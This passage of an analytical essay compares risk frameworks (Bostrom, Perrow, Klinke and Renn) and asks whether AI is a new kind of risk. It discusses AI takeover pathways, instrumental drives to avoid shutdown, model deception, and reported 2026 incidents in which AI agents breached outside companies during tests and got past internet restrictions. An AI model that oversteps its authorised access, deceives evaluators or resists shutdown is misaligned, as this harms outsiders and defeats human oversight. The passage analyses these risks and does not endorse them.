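In a type 1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. An example is the glass-and-metal bomb, or "easy nukes". The more damage a single use does, the harder the technology can be to use and still pose this threat. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person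 in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people, far more than civilisation could withstand if each could destroy a city.

Type 2a involves powerful actors, usually states, that can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. The example, "safe first strike", is an imagined Cold War in which neither side could protect its missiles. In reality, by the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack and strike back, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, the side that fired first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each government could then have attacked merely because it feared the other was about to.

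In type 2b, a great many actors have an incentive to do a little damage, though none could do much alone. In the "worse global warming" example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so ordinary driving, heating and farming might warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

In Type 0, a technology has a hidden danger, and people who have examined it with ordinary care set off the disaster by using it, without malice or rivalry. In the hypothetical example "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but expert calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

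Bostrom reserves type 0 for cases in which even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. If the builders of the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, they might have tested it anyway for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. He would class the resulting disaster as type 2a because rivalry would have driven them to take a known risk. He says a race to build superintelligence could create the same kind of vulnerability if a leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

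### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. Bostrom considers four ways to prevent a black ball from causing devastation, which suit different types of vulnerability.

| Measure | Where it helps most | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict technological development | Any type, if people recognise the dangerous technology in time | Halting all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe |
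| Change people's motives | Type 2a, where only a few powerful actors matter | Does little against type 1 |
| Preventive policing | Type 1, and type 2b if the harmful acts are hard to observe | Could worsen conflict between states |
| Global governance | Types 2a and 2b, and type 1 if some states refuse to police their people | States may have strong reasons to refuse or cheat |

Selective restriction is more realistic than a general halt. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier bomb-making. Delay is also the most natural response to type 0 risks, which are hidden, because better cooperation alone would not reveal them. But one laboratory's delay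 achieves little if careless laboratories soon do the same work.

Changing motives works poorly against type 1 because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause a catastrophe. It might take one or thousands, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of destructive people lowers it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, since log<sub>10</sub> 2 ≈ 0.3. If the number needed could lie anywhere within three orders of magnitude, halving removes about 10% of the risk, and if the range is six orders, about 5%. Changing motives is more promising against type 2a, because a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

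Bostrom thinks that protecting against a severe type 1 threat might require constant surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He estimates that if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person a year, states could watch the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

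Global governance addresses rivalry between states. In the first-strike example, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send its own inspectors to check. It might also keep its own arsenal to discourage breakout, in which a state secretly or suddenly rebuilds a capability that others have given up.

### Tyranny and the missing black ball

Many people would fear these remedies more than the danger. Universal surveillance could help a despot crush every rebellion, and it might radicalise some of the people it watches. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, no rival state would be left to show that people could live differently. A permanent tyranny of this kind would be an existential catastrophe, and could be worse than the disaster the remedy prevented.

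Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them. He suggests that control of a surveillance system could be divided so that several independent bodies must approve its use. Building a system carefully in calm times might also prevent people from building a worse one in a panic. He thinks that if terrorists had already destroyed several cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

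Bostrom argues against the compromise of waiting until a black ball appears to build the surveillance system. He says a scientific paper and a blog post explaining how to misuse its findings could leave only days to act, while building the system would take years. He also points out that decades of obvious nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament. The nuclear example is a good reason to prepare early for international negotiations, but a weaker reason to build universal surveillance in advance, because the system could be abused as soon as it exists, even if no black ball ever appears.

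The economist Robin Hanson doubts that destruction is getting easier. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series that shows small groups becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, much as extreme legal cases lead to bad law. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the world is not vulnerable, and a single discovery could create a type 1 vulnerability without any earlier trend. But Bostrom also says the case for stronger policing grows roughly in proportion to the probability that his hypothesis is true, and he does not estimate that probability. His argument therefore supports stronger policing less well than it supports the limited measures he recommends starting with, such as requiring background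 checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

### Normal accidents

In three of these four types, people do harm because they want to or because they benefit from it. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is about disasters that nobody wants. Perrow, a sociologist, began with the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

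Piccard (2011), in *Book Review*, describes the sequence. Water, perhaps a cup of it, leaked from a seal and produced a false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but their valves had been shut since maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the lights that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then opened to reduce pressure and failed to close again. The control panel showed that the valve had received the order to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. All this took 13 seconds. Later the operators cut back the emergency flow of water, as their training required, and over half of the core melted.

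In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow calls this a system accident because several small failures combined in a way that nobody had foreseen. The plant's staff could have handled each one on its own. Two properties make such accidents possible. Interactive complexity means that failures in separate parts can affect each other in unexpected ways. Tight coupling means that processes run quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. A system with both will eventually have an accident that defeats its safeguards. Perrow calls it "normal" because it follows from the design, even if it is very rare.

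He arranged technologies and organisations on a chart with these two properties as its axes:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A dam failure can be impossible to stop, but engineers understand what is happening. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant can have failures that are both unexpected and impossible to stop, which makes it hard to manage. Fast-moving failures require central control, but unexpected ones require that the operators nearest to them be free to act. Perrow doubts that one organisation can provide both.

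Piccard explains that Perrow based his policy advice on a chart of catastrophic potential against the cost of alternatives, which he divided into three regions. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which have great catastrophic potential and, in his judgement, affordable alternatives. He recommended restricting some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerating and improving chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road travel. In his theory, chemical plants are as prone to system accidents as nuclear plants, but he treats the two differently because they differ in catastrophic potential and in how hard they are to replace.

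Critics called high-reliability theorists, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few serious accidents. They attribute this to constant training, learning from mistakes and a commitment to safety at every level. On an American aircraft carrier, for example, officers control routine operations through a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor can halt a landing when something looks wrong. That is evidence against Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot combine central and local control. Perrow replies by citing Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, which supported Perrow's theory. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow expects system accidents to be rare, so a long safe record does not refute him.

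The famous disasters of the 1980s support the theory less than one might expect. Perrow concedes that Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger shuttle loss and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He also notes that hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like Bhopal, but only one has. American officials counted 17 releases over 20 years that could have been comparable disasters if the wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby had been different. A catastrophe requires several conditions at once, so catastrophes can be uncommon even if accidents are inevitable.

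### The verdict on nuclear power

When Three Mile Island failed, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, fewer than 35 of them with reactors of that size. Perrow argued that more accidents would come with time. The world total has since grown to roughly 20,000, and major accidents have followed at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, as he expected. Perrow (2011) presented Fukushima as the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster that his theory predicts. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded the following year that it could and should have been foreseen and prevented, which would make it an example of poor regulation.

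His recommendation to abandon nuclear power has fared worse. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but most countries with nuclear power have kept it, and China has built many new plants. Perrow also left the routine harm from burning fossil fuels out of his analysis because it is not accidental. Coal was often the alternative to nuclear power, and by standard estimates it kills hundreds of times more people for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution. A country with plenty of cheap clean energy could still reasonably follow his advice. Perrow later acknowledged that engineers might in time make nuclear plants highly reliable.

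### Classes based on what people know

Perrow's policy chart requires an estimate of how large a catastrophe a technology could cause, and for some technologies nobody can make one. The German researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn developed a classification that takes this ignorance into account. The 1999 report *Prometheus unbound* contains an early version, and *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) applies the approach to risks whose effects spread far beyond where they begin.

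One classification of risks uses criteria that include the extent of the damage, its probability and the uncertainty about both. Other criteria are how widely the harm spreads, how long it lasts, whether people can reverse it, how late it appears, who bears it and how strongly the public reacts. Ordinary risks with limited, well-understood effects need only routine regulation. The more difficult ones fall into six classes with names from Greek myth.

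| Class | State of knowledge | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Experts know that the damage could be enormous and the probability is low | Large dams, nuclear power | Reduce the possible damage and prepare for accidents |
| Cyclops | Experts can estimate the damage but not the probability | Earthquakes | Study the probability, prevent surprises and prepare for emergencies |
| Pythia | Experts can estimate neither with confidence | Some releases of genetically modified organisms | Take precautions, contain the technology and do more research |
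| Pandora | Experts only suspect damage, but the cause spreads widely and lasts | Long-lived chemical pollutants | Limit use and develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | Experts expect serious damage, but it comes so late that people ignore the warning | Climate change | Build public awareness and long-term commitment |
| Medusa | Experts see little danger, but the public is frightened | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust and involve the public |

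Each name is a reminder of its problem. Cyclops had one eye and so saw only one side, and nobody believed Cassandra's true prophecies. The first two strategies rely on scientific risk assessment, those for Pythia and Pandora on precaution, and those for Cassandra and Medusa on public discussion.

Nuclear weapons fit the Cyclops class best. Experts disagree about nuclear winter, but they agree that a large nuclear war would do enormous damage. The probability of such a war is much more uncertain. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller have argued that the risk was always very low.

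Advanced AI belongs in the Pythia class because researchers disagree about both the likelihood and the size of the worst outcomes. If developers let anyone download a dangerous system, it would also resemble Pandora, since nobody could recall the copies. Someone convinced that disaster is coming would instead class AI as Cassandra, and someone who considers the alarm baseless would class it as Medusa. The same criteria would then lead to opposite policies, which is the scheme's main weakness. It works best once experts broadly agree on what they know.

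### Conflicting advice

For the cases that the schemes did not originally cover, the table applies their criteria.

| Technology | Bostrom | Perrow | Klinke and Renn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Grey ball: keep bomb materials hard to make | Abandon it | Damocles: keep it, but limit the worst accident |
| Nuclear weapons | Type 2a if a first strike becomes safe: global governance | Abandon them | Cyclops: study the odds and prevent surprises |
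| Engineered pathogens | Type 1 if they become easy to make: restrict access, then police | Restrict the research | Pythia: precaution and containment |
| Advanced AI | Type 2a in a race: global governance | Abandon or restrict, depending on the cost of doing without it | Pythia: precaution and containment |

Nuclear power is the simplest case in which these approaches conflict. Perrow would close the plants because he thinks no amount of care can make them safe enough. A regulator who followed the Damocles strategy would keep them running with stronger containment and better evacuation plans. In Bostrom's view, the type of fuel may matter more than either response, because a reactor programme that spreads enrichment technology could help people make bombs even if no reactor ever melts down.

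The schemes conflict even about how to make an existing nuclear arsenal safer. Perrow's theory favours loosening the coupling, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles so that a false alarm cannot quickly become a launch. Yet weapons that take hours to prepare are vulnerable to a surprise attack, and in a crisis that could tempt an enemy to strike first. The United States once kept some of its bombers in the air continuously so that no attack could destroy them all, which protected its ability to retaliate but increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. Missile submarines ease the problem because they can stay hidden and do not need to launch at the first warning.

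All three schemes support restrictions on engineered pathogens, but they differ on what to do if restrictions fail. Bostrom's fallback is surveillance reliable enough to stop every attempt, since a single success might kill billions. Such a system would connect billions of sensors to software and to officers who had to act within minutes. On Perrow's theory, a system this complex and tightly coupled would eventually fail in a way its designers had not imagined. High-reliability theorists would be more hopeful, but their best examples are organisations that repeat familiar tasks, whereas this one would have to recognise an unprecedented attack. Limiting the number of people who can make the pathogen is therefore safer than relying on surveillance.

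A smaller disagreement is about how to respond to public fear. When the public fears a technology that experts are sure is harmless, Klinke and Renn's Medusa strategy is to win the public's trust, while Perrow would avoid the technology because "unreasonable fears are nevertheless real fears".

For AI, the choice of strategy depends on the danger. Under the Pythia strategy, a developer would move slowly, contain each new system and study it before going further. Following Perrow's theory, the developer would also limit how quickly one system's errors could spread to others. But if the main danger is a race, Bostrom expects caution by one developer to accomplish little, because a more reckless rival can take the lead. Developers would need an agreement that also binds their competitors, and proposals to ban superintelligence face the same difficulty. If the main danger is misuse by individuals,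 keeping powerful systems in a few closely monitored companies would help, but it would also concentrate power and leave fewer chances to catch a failure.

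## Whether AI is a new kind of risk

"AI risk" covers several dangers with different causes, some of which resemble hazards that governments have handled for decades. The case for treating AI as a new kind of risk rests mostly on the claim that an AI system could pursue its own aims against human opposition.

### Pathways from AI to catastrophe

Most of the literature describes some version of four pathways:

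- Misuse, as when a terrorist uses an AI system to make a biological weapon.
- Accident: a system fails at something people want it to do, as when a self-driving car misreads the road.
- Loss of control: unlike in an accident, the system succeeds, but at something people do not want.
- Structural or gradual harm: AI changes the conditions under which people, companies and governments act. The danger grows even if nobody misuses a system and every system works as designed.

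Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for a structural category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They thought analysts focused too much on the last step before a harm, when a person misuses a technology or a machine malfunctions. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended, but the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to start and widen the war, though there is still debate about how much the timetables mattered.

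Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking what would happen if one person behaved better. If a terrorist gave up or an engineer took more care, a misuse or accident risk would fall sharply, but a structural risk would stay about the same. For example, AI might help a state track its rival's submarines and missiles. The rival might then escalate first in a crisis, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike", even if its leaders were competent and wanted peace. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, though the war itself might not involve any AI systems.

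The same incident can be classed as both a technical failure and a result of competitive pressure. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit at the time, and better sensors would not have removed the pressure to compete.

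Negligence is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. A developer who releases a system despite known dangers does not intend harm, but "accident" can sound like an excuse. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent disasters between the two categories. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

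The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. That is reasonable from a regulator's point of view, since both are faults in a product. But it puts systems too weak to do their job in the same category as systems strong enough to defeat their operators, and the remedy for the first problem is often a more capable system.

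In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) rates six possible AI catastrophes on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether people or AI systems cause it, whether the system succeeds or fails at its task, and whether one event leads to the next in a simple line or through feedback. Chin also finds a historical precedent for each catastrophe.

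| Catastrophe | Intended? | Who or what causes it | Causal path | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Yes | People | Linear | Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Varies | Linear | Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges |
| Sudden loss of control | Varies | AI | Linear | Military coup in Chile, 1973 |
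| Gradual loss of control | No | Varies | Non-linear | Stock market "Flash Crash", 2010 |
| Environmental damage | No | Varies | Linear | Ozone depletion |
| Geopolitical conflict | No | Varies | Non-linear | Cold War proxy wars |

Sudden loss of control is the only pathway in which AI itself is the cause, and it has the loosest precedent. Chin chose the Chilean coup as that precedent because a capable opponent planned in secret and quickly took power from an established government, and because the result was hard to reverse. But people carried out the whole coup. Chin also observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover rarely spell out the physical steps, and has to model this pathway on a fictional scenario. The other rows have firmer precedents, although modern AI played no part in any of them.

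### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the escape of an uncontrollable superintelligence, leads to human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

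The accumulative hypothesis conflicts with a common definition of existential catastrophe. Ord limits the term to a single decisive event, which excludes a series of events that are bad only when added together. On that definition, AI-generated propaganda and mass unemployment are social problems, which researchers usually study separately from extinction. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation hides how social problems could add up to an existential one.

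The mechanism has four stages. A disturbance, such as a faulty model or a wave of fake news, begins in one place. It spreads through connections between systems, as when other software relies on the faulty model's output. Feedback then amplifies it. Finally, a system under growing strain passes a threshold, and a small further disturbance changes the state of the whole system.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for workers to retrain. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and people can no longer tell whether a message really came from a friend. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Criminals control enough networked household devices to attack power grids. A society could probably cope with any one of these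 problems, but together they remove what it would need to do so, including public trust, working institutions and reliable information.

This form of risk is not unique to AI. Climate change has a similar structure, since no single emission matters much but the total does. The idea also resembles the "boring apocalypses" of Liu and colleagues.

The last step is the weakest, because Kasirzadeh leaves the location of the thresholds to other research and the evidence that a collapse would be permanent is thin. The 2010 Flash Crash, which Chin uses as the precedent for gradual loss of control, supports the claim that slow change can end in sudden failure. Automated trading had spread for years before one large sell order set off a cascade that erased almost 1 trillion dollars of market value. But the market rebounded within half an hour, and regulators responded with new curbs on trading, such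 as automatic halts. A persuasive case for accumulative existential risk would have to explain why this kind of repair would stop working. Perhaps the regulators themselves would depend on the failing systems, or the public would no longer believe the regulators.

### Four premises for a new class

The strongest argument that AI is a new kind of risk is that people could lose control of it. A sufficiently capable AI system might hide from inspectors and look for ways around containment, which radiation from a leaking reactor does not do. On this argument, such a system could pursue goals, adapt to countermeasures, copy itself and improve itself. Pathogens and hostile states are the best comparisons for judging whether these properties are new, because pathogens replicate and evolve, and states make plans.

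In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026) stresses that AI could have goals. Zweibelson writes that a nuclear bomb cannot decide to become something else or to serve another end, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI could turn against its operators. Pathogens have no goals either. Hostile states do, and can pursue them for decades, so the new element would be a manufactured product with goals.

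Two theses explain why an AI's goals might be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, it has a reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off, which would reduce the number of paperclips, and because their bodies contain useful material.

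The two theses show that such a system is conceivable but not that anyone is likely to build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone would. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before giving a similar system control of anything important. One objection is that a more capable system might behave well in tests and misbehave only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. The disagreement is over whether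 detection will improve as fast as the ability to deceive.

Pathogens adapt very effectively. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and viruses change until the immune system no longer recognises them. But evolution has no foresight, so a virus cannot prepare for a vaccine that does not yet exist. A hostile state can anticipate countermeasures, read its opponent's plans and hide a weapons programme from inspectors. An AI that can plan would adapt as a state does, perhaps far faster. Defenders would have similar tools, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI already helps software companies find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. Which side gains more may vary by field.

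**Copying.** Viruses copy themselves better than any existing AI system, and computer worms have copied themselves for decades. States cannot copy themselves, and they need more than twenty years to train a new scientist. A copied AI model would keep all of its skills, so Zweibelson imagines a system that can write a competitive doctoral thesis and then duplicates itself a thousand times. Makrehchi (2025) adds in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the numbers that training produces. But just as a virus needs hosts, every running copy of a model needs chips and electricity, and their owners can cut off access.

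**Self-improvement.** Pathogens become fitter only through evolution, while states can develop new weapons through research, as the United States did when it built an atomic bomb within a few years of deciding to. But human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and AI could remove that limit. The paper estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that improvements made after training add perhaps another threefold a year. Multiplied together, these come to about 40-fold a year, which the paper states more cautiously as over 30-fold. Once AI systems could replace human researchers, total research effort would grow at closer to the AI rate, and a century of technological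 progress might take less than a decade.

This premise has the least precedent and involves the most guesswork. The threefold gain after training is an informal company estimate, and the conclusion assumes that rapid growth continues after AI matches human researchers. Much research also depends on slow experiments, as the paper recognises for drug development and particle physics. In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the system. For example, a better design does not make a hospital adopt a product or speed up a clinical trial. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, but people still direct it.

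None of the four properties is unique to AI, but their combination would be, since pathogens copy themselves but don't plan, and states plan but can't copy themselves. An AI opponent, unlike a state, might also have no population or territory to lose. Governments have tended not to use biological weapons against each other partly because they expect retaliation, and it is unclear what would similarly deter a system that could run anywhere.

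### The agent incidents of 2026

Until recently, the agency argument relied almost entirely on thought experiments. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking abilities. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access.

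These incidents support part of the agency premise, because the agents took steps nobody had asked for and worked around barriers. The incidents also count against a central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor, that the risks of AI arise during deployment rather than development. Outsiders suffered these breaches during testing and training, before any release. Their essay relies on low-stakes tests to reveal bad behaviour before it matters. The tests did reveal bad behaviour, but some of them were not low-stakes.

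However, the incidents do not show AI systems seeking power for its own sake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and they seem to have broken into a real company by pursuing that task much too far. This is at most a mild form of instrumental convergence, far from a plan to disempower anyone. The incidents are also not evidence that AI can sustain itself outside its developers' control or improve itself without them.

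These episodes also give a poor estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because hacking evaluations push agents towards this behaviour. There are too few of them to establish a trend. Human error also contributed. Anthropic misconfigured its tests, so what happened in them was an accident in the ordinary sense, even if it was also something more.

The evidence on shutdown is similarly mixed. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article from September 2026, Broad and Metz note that companies can still simply switch off an AI system that goes rogue. OpenAI's response to the September incident supports this. But switching off a system requires knowing what it is doing, and some experts in the article worry that future systems will resist being shut down.

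### AI as an amplifier

Many policy specialists think the search for a new category of risk is a distraction. In *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists describes an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The project concluded that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks rather than simply adding a new category.

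The evidence for this view is strongest where people remain in charge. Chin finds no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown way of making a biological weapon. AI provides "uplift", making some of the known steps easier or available to less skilled people. Researchers disagree about how much uplift chatbots give on their own, but combining them with specialised biological design tools presents a clearer danger. Broad and Metz report that Anthropic said in September that it had stopped several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. The defences are largely familiar, including controls on materials and preparation for epidemics.

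Even if AI only amplifies old risks, it can change them so much that they may need new defences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technological history of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The weapons and the rivalry would have been the same, but leaders prevented war by taking time to think, and they would not have had that time.

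The main objection to the Federation of American Scientists' conclusion is that the project behind it examined how AI affected fields that were already dangerous. This approach will find amplification wherever it exists, but it is poorly suited to detecting a danger with no established field, such as a system that people cannot stop. The conclusion that AI "doesn't simply" introduce a new category of risk also leaves open the possibility that AI does introduce one while also amplifying existing ones.

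### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, but still expect it to transform the economy over decades. They claim that people can keep control of it as they have of other powerful technologies, without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson treats whether AI is normal as the question underlying the whole debate.

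Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how slowly inventions change the world. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos made little difference to productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit. If AI spreads in the same way, institutions will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competitive pressure to neglect safety is an old problem that regulators have often solved, in industries from steamboats to meatpacking. They also cite self-driving cars as a hopeful example, since Uber's lax unit failed and the company sold it, while the more cautious Waymo became the leader.

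This account of Uber differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, but both can be true. Competition encouraged the engineers to disable the brake, and the market and regulators punished the carelessness after someone had died. Correcting mistakes after the harm is tolerable for car crashes, and is roughly how steamboats became safer, but it would be useless for a disaster that left nobody to learn from it.

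Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions. They call a risk speculative if its true chance might be zero and research could settle the question. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the uncertainty was in their measurements, and further observations resolved it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider nuclear war speculative, because its chance over the next decade depends on events that have not happened yet.

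This distinction is useful, but "speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty, not the size of the danger. YR4 was worth tracking because nobody yet knew whether it would hit. Astronomers could settle that question from a safe distance, whereas some questions about a superintelligence might have no answer until someone built it.

If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor would worry most about inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the decline of the free press, with AI amplifying instabilities that already exist. They see a resemblance to accumulative risk, but object that Kasirzadeh's account still depends heavily on villains such as cyberattackers, while their own concern is "the current path of capitalism". They also think such harms are very serious but unlikely to be existential.

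Critics reply that the word "normal" does not fit AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the future systems in the essay seem able to think and generalise almost as people do, and questions whether that can be called normal. In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they mean people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. On this reading, the thesis is partly advice, and the incidents of 2026 do not refute it, though they do weaken the prediction that ordinary methods of control will be enough.

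The essay also leaves out military AI, because much of it is secret and needs separate analysis. It therefore does not address the main concern of people who most fear war between states that use AI, including many who hold the amplifier view.

### AI as a break with past strategy

Zweibelson rejects both views. He argues that existing military thought cannot cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that greatly exceed human ability in every relevant field. He proposes "techno-eschatology" instead, adapting a term from the mathematician and peace researcher Anatol Rapoport. Rapoport called a philosophy of war eschatological if it expected a final battle that would end all war, as some religious movements and Marxists have done. In Zweibelson's version, technology brings about the final contest, either between states racing to build AGI or between people and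 AGI.

Zweibelson opens with a fictional example in which an American AGI takes over the country's defences in 2030, after insisting that only it can stop its Chinese rival. Within hours the two systems have destroyed each other and almost all advanced technology, leaving people in seventeenth-century conditions and unsure which side won. Zweibelson calls this kind of conflict "phantasmal war" because it attacks a society's shared sense of reality instead of its army. He also expects that a state about to lose the race might consider a nuclear first strike, which would make AGI dangerous before anyone had built it.

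Zweibelson's best point is that strategists usually assume a weapon will serve whoever holds it. If a weapon can change its own purpose, winning the race to build it does not guarantee safety. This also undermines his case for the "Free World" winning the race, since victory is worth much less if the winner cannot control the weapon. He recognises that the winner would still face existential dangers, but does not explain why they would be smaller than the danger of losing.

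The argument also assumes its most important premise. He defines AGI as beyond human understanding, so by definition it defeats every human plan. He says people might lose a phantasmal war without noticing, which means almost no observation could count against the theory. It describes an extreme possibility, but nobody can use it to judge whether that possibility is getting closer.

Makrehchi offers something more testable. He thinks AI resembles ordinary computing in most of its effects and may be unprecedented in its worst ones, and he proposes five signs of a real break with the past:

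- Simple trends stop predicting how well AI systems perform.
- Systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data cease to limit progress.
- Change overwhelms schools, labour markets and the law within months, when they need years to adapt.

The incidents of 2026 are mainly relevant to the third sign, and they are ambiguous. Oversight failed to prevent the breaches, but Anthropic disclosed its own, and OpenAI stopped the training run in which an agent had got past its restrictions. Makrehchi is optimistic partly because societies eventually absorbed every earlier shock, from the printing press to nuclear weapons. That record is less reassuring than it looks, because no civilisation could look back on a shock that had ended it.

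### Fear of the unfamiliar

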